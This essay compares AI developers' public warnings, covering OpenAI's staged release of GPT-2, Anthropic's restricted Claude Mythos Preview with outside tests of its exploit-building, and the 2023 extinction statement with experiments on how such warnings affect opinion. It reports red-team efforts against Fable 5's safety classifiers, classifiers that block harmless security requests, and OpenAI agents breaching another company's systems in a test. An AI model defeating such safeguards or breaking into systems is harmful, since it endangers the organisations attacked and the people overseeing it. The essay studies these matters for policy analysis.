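Tornado forecasters usually learn within the hour whether they were right, and they issue thousands of warnings a year, so they can use their record to set the threshold for the next one. An AI developer may warn only a few times, each time about a different danger. If nothing happens, it may be impossible to tell whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked.

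## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: two models held back from general release

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who put off experiments they had not yet done, an AI developer that worries about a new model has usually built it already and has to decide who may use it. OpenAI faced that decision in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote convincing text, and Anthropic faced it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which found weaknesses in software and worked out how to attack them. Each company announced its model, described its dangers and kept it from the public. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part in both episodes, having put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic.

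OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2 and released the full model within nine months of announcing it. Outside tests confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Claude Mythos, but nobody knows how many attacks restricting its release prevented.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given a sentence or two, it continued in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. GPT-2 did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

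OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could build something similar, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

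In May 2019 OpenAI turned the restriction into a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps, or gives it to selected users first, so that people can watch for harm before access widens. OpenAI published the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, because the larger ones wrote coherent text more reliably, and shared the unpublished versions with research partners under a legal agreement.

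| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples from each version, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

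### Nine months of evidence

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, they had the model continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable attempts. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles. In a second study, the researchers did not hand-pick the stories, and readers gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

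OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. This was sensible given that the company had already published the version that scored 6.72, since the gap suggested that the final release would add little danger. But the comparison couldn't show how much danger the earlier releases had added.

Convincing fakes would matter less if software could reliably spot them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, described a simple detector that was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest version. But OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, because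 most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a model, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 of the model's posts and 495 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. To find out whether anyone was actually misusing the model, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but few seemed able to carry it out, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after the February announcement had prompted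 these discussions, in which case the warning had drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. They also acknowledged that monitoring public forums reveals little about skilled criminals or governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish one too but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The chip company NVIDIA trained a model more than five times as large. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since anyone determined enough could reproduce the results.

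On 5 November OpenAI released the full model and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than they had thought, but they expected misusing language models to require less skill and money over time.

### Hype or rehearsal?

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that language-processing researchers had reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. VentureBeat pointed out that the wider research community could not fully verify or replicate the results. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on the decision to withhold the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing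 them up.

EFF's criticism was fair, because in February OpenAI had not published any study of how credible readers found the text, or any record of attempted misuse. It had offered only some hand-picked samples and a list of things that might go wrong. The complaint about access was also fair, although the restrictions affected some researchers more than others. A company such as NVIDIA could train its own model, while a university group without the computing power had to wait or negotiate. Only four institutions became research partners, after what Solaiman and colleagues called "extensive negotiation".

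According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI maintained throughout that the staged release of GPT-2 was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. By November other developers had released larger models, so holding back GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the original decision and argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse the models they released.

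Some developers learned from GPT-2's staged release. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in a similar way. But staged release is easy to get wrong. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

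Who chooses the first users also matters, because a tester who depends on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish anything unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Five years later Anthropic still chose its own partners, though it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

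The nine-month delay did little harm, so even a modest chance of large-scale misuse could have justified it. The damage to OpenAI's credibility is harder to measure. Its announcement never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but people came to describe it that way. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted a flurry of such coverage during the first debate. When the full model came out, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

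### What Anthropic restricted in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available. The danger this time was that Mythos could find software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and build exploits (working methods of using them) with little human help. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that they and their colleagues at Anthropic were most worried about the model's ability to turn a vulnerability into a finished exploit.

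Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who could use the model. Eleven launch partners besides Anthropic had access, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All had to use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, understood the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare.

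Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, even though automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times.

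The company also published a system card, a long document describing a model's abilities and how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. According to a footnote, the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's written rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under those rules, Anthropic judged that the risks from weapons, misaligned models and automated research remained low. The company's best-known safety rules therefore did not require the restriction, and less cautious managers could have released Mythos without breaking them.

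On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Claude Mythos. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how soon the release followed Anthropic's statement that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

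Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. They pass most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without finding a method that worked on everything, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, the US government ordered access to both models suspended under export controls the week after the launch, and Anthropic later restored access. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the upgraded Fable 5.1 was generally available,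 while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

Anthropic released Fable 5 only 18 days after its statement about inadequate safeguards. The classifiers may have improved that fast, and Anthropic published evidence that they worked. But the company decided for itself when they were good enough, and it stood to earn money by deciding sooner.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute described a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The institute called this a step up but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended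 system, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in a May retest, a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On exploits, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests on an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5.

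The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was much less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer tool whose volunteer maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in making fewer mistakes and better judging which flaws mattered.

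Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited a report that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a preselected piece of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. It also provides little evidence of how well those models can build exploits, where the case for Mythos was strongest.

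Critics had a stronger case about one of Anthropic's demonstrations. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos built working exploits far more often than earlier models. But the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the system card, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding it. Readers who took the test as proof that Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser overinterpreted it, because it measured only one part of an attack under easy conditions.

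### What defenders without access lost

For the first eight weeks, about 50 organisations could use Mythos to check their software. A small software firm or a hospital's security team had to use public models. Their disadvantage is hard to measure, but the evidence on Mythos's strengths gives some idea of it.

If Schneier was right that other models found flaws just as well, defenders without Mythos lost little. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool built on its public models, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The curl result also suggests they lost little. But Epoch AI's view that Mythos raised fewer false alarms implies a real loss for small teams, which have the fewest people to check each report.

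Outsiders also benefited from the partners' work. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, making everyone who installed the update safer. Fixes came more slowly to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed.

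These figures weaken the case that an earlier general release would have helped defenders much, since more people with Mythos would have sent more reports to the same overworked volunteers. But the figures also cast doubt on the head start that the restriction was supposed to give defenders. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the announcement, when most of the known flaws in open-source software were still unfixed. From then on, the classifiers were the public's main protection.

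The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions included much of the work that security staff and biologists wanted to do. Anthropic admitted that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers. A defender outside the vetted group could therefore buy Fable 5 in June and still not get its full help with security. Anthropic did not open an expanded programme until 6 October. It had three levels of access, and any qualifying security professional could apply.

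### Comparing the two warnings

OpenAI decided to hold GPT-2 back before it had collected most of its evidence. In February 2019 it could show that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but it could only guess whether propagandists, who already had people to write for them, would want it. Anthropic could point to flaws in important software that the maintainers had confirmed and repaired. It still had to guess what attackers would do with Mythos, but criminals were already making a lot of money from flaws of this kind.

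Outsiders had trouble checking either company's account. Anyone could try the small version of GPT-2, and several groups built their own versions within months, but the public had no access to Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought it seemed overhyped, partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate it, and Schneier objected to being told "trust us".

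Anthropic had a better excuse than OpenAI for withholding its evidence, since publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers exploit it. It did publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let it prove later that it knew about particular flaws in April. It also had outside security firms check most of a sample of 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. The model's unchecked totals were therefore too high, but the danger was still real. Early counts of published flaws were likely to be low because the industry customarily waits up to 90 days before publishing one. An early count by VulnCheck found 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing, far short of "thousands".

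Both companies gained attention by describing their own work as dangerous. OpenAI had little to sell in 2019, and ended its announcement by saying it was hiring. Anthropic had much more at stake. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. Once partners used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. It also gave up nine weeks of sales to everyone else, which a company interested only in revenue might not have done. The partners gained as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, had the best available tool before their smaller competitors.

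OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though it was hesitant and did little harm. The full release in November was a fair test because anybody could then use the largest version without restriction. The company's earlier monitoring had also given little reason to expect trouble. OpenAI had stated its doubts plainly, but they made no difference to the headlines. A developer that warns of a danger it considers only possible should expect many people to hear that the danger is certain.

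There is little sign that the GPT-2 episode made people ignore Anthropic seven years later. Many of the world's largest technology companies joined Glasswing, and the British government tested the model. Those who accused Anthropic of crying wolf mostly complained about its evidence on Mythos. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that only about seven of the system card's nearly 250 pages dealt with security. The independent tests support Anthropic's claims about exploits. Its claim of a leap in finding flaws is less certain, and the company would have been easier to believe if it had presented the two claims separately.

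No catastrophic attack using Mythos has come to light. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but they ran on different models and were taking part in a test. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* argues that a lack of visible disasters is weak evidence of exaggeration, because safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to change their methods, and victims may not have noticed the breaches yet. That is reasonable, but it also means that Anthropic's warning may never be tested as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was. Anthropic has not released a Mythos-class model to the public without safeguards, and it would be reckless to do so just to settle the argument.

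## The 2023 extinction statement and experiments on what such warnings do

The warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos each concerned one model and what people might do with it. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a much broader warning, one sentence long. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people.

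Nobody can yet say whether that warning was a false alarm, but researchers have studied how people respond to such warnings. In the largest set of experiments, headlines about an AI catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they worried less about present harms. In another test, extinction was the least effective of six themes for getting Americans to act. The statement's effect on governments is harder to establish, because politicians quoted it but had started working on AI before it appeared.

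### How the company heads came to sign

A San Francisco non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the sentence and collected the signatures. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that a few prominent experts saw it first, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. By the day of publication, it had more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

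If Hendrycks was right, the statement disclosed to the public that the people running the leading companies thought their own technology might one day end humanity, which is worth knowing even without technical detail.

In March 2023 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few were from the leading companies. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman criticised the letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In its later statement, Hendrycks's group asked for no particular policy. He told Roose that a long menu of interventions would dilute the message. The short text also let people sign who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. DW's *Top AI executives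 warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement's preamble, which explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

The statement had prominent signatories, but they gave no probability of extinction and no evidence. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign as honestly as someone who put it at one in two, and experts' estimates do differ that widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research in 2023 and considers it effectively zero. A government deciding whether a costly precaution is worthwhile needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth. The biologists were also uncertain about the danger in their 1974 letter, but they named two types of experiment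 to suspend and a condition for resuming them.

Meyer, writing in Fortune on the day of publication, thought the lack of detail had helped to attract executives such as Altman because it made the technology look powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options. This is right about the text but a little unfair to Altman. A week earlier, he and two other OpenAI executives had called for an international safety body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he had also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models.

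Some developers disagreed with the warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun, who did not sign, had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed. Expertise and inside access evidently did not lead everyone to the same view.

### What Altman told the Senate

Two weeks before the statement, on 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and that AI companies "ought to be required to test their systems, disclose known risks" and give independent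 researchers access. His proposal would come close to making the duty to assess and disclose a legal requirement.

Altman largely welcomed regulation. He told the senators that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures*, 2023), and he supported a national AI regulator (Akin Gump, *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing*, 2023). He also wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies that could train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, 2023). Such rules would spare small firms, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted to burden them. But a licence can protect established companies from new competitors.

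Altman was less definite about what might go wrong. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether language models could manipulate undecided voters, Altman replied "I'm nervous about it", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023). Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. CNN (2023) quoted him as saying that AI would affect them, that reducing the harm would be mostly up to government, and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future.

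Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman answered that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Altman had concealed nothing, since Blumenthal had just read out his earlier view, but a developer who believes extinction is possible should say so plainly when legislators ask about it, and say how likely he thinks it is. The hearing was a better place for this than an open letter because the senators could have asked Altman for his reasons.

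### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought the statement was harmful as well as vague. They argued that focusing on a hypothetical catastrophe would distract from what AI was already doing, such as spreading propaganda and reproducing prejudice. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In an essay for *Scientific American*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna also complained that too much AI research came from corporate laboratories and that much of it was "junk science". A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess extreme risks, quotes the editorial and replies to it.

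The signatories saw no need to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing other harms from AI. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's press release that governments should deal with misinformation and malicious use while also confronting the risk of extinction. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist and signatory, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address one of these challenges in time. The later essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues, more optimistically, that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others.

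Either side could be right. People have limited attention, so a new worry may push out an old one, but the old one might have nothing to do with AI. Someone who first reads about AI because of a warning about extinction might go on to read about biased hiring software. The objection also combines claims about public concern, money and officials' time, which need different evidence.

Early funding decisions did not support the claim that talk of extinction draws money away from AI's current harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the same group had been $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Funders had not lost interest, though they might have given more without the talk of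 extinction.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

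Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. In the table, "significant" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

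| Belief | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not asked | +0.25, significant |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

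As expected, the headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but in February they rose. The only result supporting the objection came in May, when the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and in the same experiment the headlines seemed, if anything, to make immediate harms look more likely. The larger June experiment reproduced neither result.

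An experiment may find no effect only because it was too small to detect one. The June figures are fairly reassuring on this point, since they imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for perceived impact, which makes a fall as large as the one in May unlikely. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment would have missed an effect confined to Britain. The format also changed, from each person rating one statement about each kind of risk in May to everyone rating all the statements in June.

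The June participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Oddly, they thought both would have about the same impact if they happened. Perhaps they did not take the existential scenarios literally, or perhaps they gave any serious harm a high score.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, but did not follow them over the next few months. Their control group had also lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiments tested the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. The experiments also could not show what happens when warnings continue for years without a catastrophe, which is closer to what economists studied using tornado records.

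In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The evidence supports that wording better than it supports the article's categorical title. She does not seem to have wanted a result that would please the signatories, since she called extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

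### Which warnings move people?

Even if a warning doesn't harm other causes, it may fail to get anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared extinction with more familiar dangers in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They are also campaigners. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, and they wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public in favour of stricter AI policy.

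On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person was shown four randomly chosen messages 15 times, and each time picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's summary that it did worst "across all demographics" is therefore slightly too strong.

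This method ranks messages against each other, so one always finishes last, even if it persuades people. The study had no group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages encouraged or discouraged action. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or contacting a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could greatly lower the theme's score, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

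Trippenbach and colleagues had mixed incentives. They said that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to do worse than others. But the result did favour the strategy they recommend. They explained it by saying that people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and find it hard to relate to unfamiliar dangers. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine them. The result does fit their search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

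Campaigners can reasonably lead with whatever theme works best, but developers have less freedom. An executive who thought extinction was the gravest danger, but talked about jobs because audiences preferred it, would be misreporting his own view. It would be just as misleading for an executive who was most worried about jobs to talk about extinction for the same reason.

Warnings may change specialists' views less than the public's. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading assigned at random. Three of the four readings were warnings: a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article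 that did not mention extinction, served as the comparison.

No reading shifted opinions significantly, although they trended slightly towards more concern. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only large changes. About one in ten of the people Field invited responded, and those with an interest in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Many of the experts already agreed with part of the message. Before reading anything, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% considered such risks overstated.

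Field also found that experts who knew the basic concepts of AI safety tended to worry more, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The experiment provides little support for this explanation, since reading material barely changed people's minds. Worry could also lead people to learn the concepts, because those who are already worried have more reason to do so.

None of these researchers tested the same warning with different speakers. That comparison would be the most useful one for developers, because a company leader has inside knowledge and a stake in what people believe, while an independent scientist usually has less of both. Field's participants liked Russell's text best, but it differed from the others in content as well as authorship. So it is unclear whether the company heads' signatures made the 2023 statement more or less persuasive.

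### From the statement to Bletchley and the White House

The clearest links between the statement and policy are speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. According to *Big bang, low bar*, extinction had also come up in the White House and Downing Street before the summit.

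Both governments had started to act before the statement was published, so their quoting it does not show that they acted because of it. Roose noted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to talk about regulation, before they signed the statement. Sunak met the same three executives on 24 May. The British government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, which seems too little time to conceive and plan an event of that size. The statement may have influenced the agenda or made the summit easier to justify. But ChatGPT had been public for six months by then, and the executives' private meetings with heads of government may have mattered more than their signatures.

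The summit does give the distraction objection some support. Of its four discussions about risks, three dealt with severe dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and one with harms to society, including threats to democracy and human rights. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and job losses. On the first of its two days, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Most of the time went to extreme risks, but this came at the expense of present harms only if the governments would otherwise have met to discuss those harms, which is doubtful.

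President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is harder to connect to the statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, much as Blumenthal had proposed in May. It also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the displacement of workers, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The order mentions neither extinction nor the statement, so the case for a connection rests on timing and the White House's contacts with the same executives. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

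A committee of the UK's House of Lords reacted against the warnings. It thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But it could not rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there might be no early signs of one.

### Local officials and new laws

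Local politicians' attitudes did change over this period. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

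The survey can't isolate the effect of the warnings on this change. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause and the Senate hearing all came between the first survey and the end of the second. The extinction statement probably appeared after the second survey had begun, so many officials may have answered before it was published. Hatz and colleagues also questioned different people each time, so part of the change could reflect differences in who chose to take part.

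They did include one small experiment. Before asking about the period up to 2100, they reminded about half of the officials, chosen at random, that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder did not significantly change the answers.

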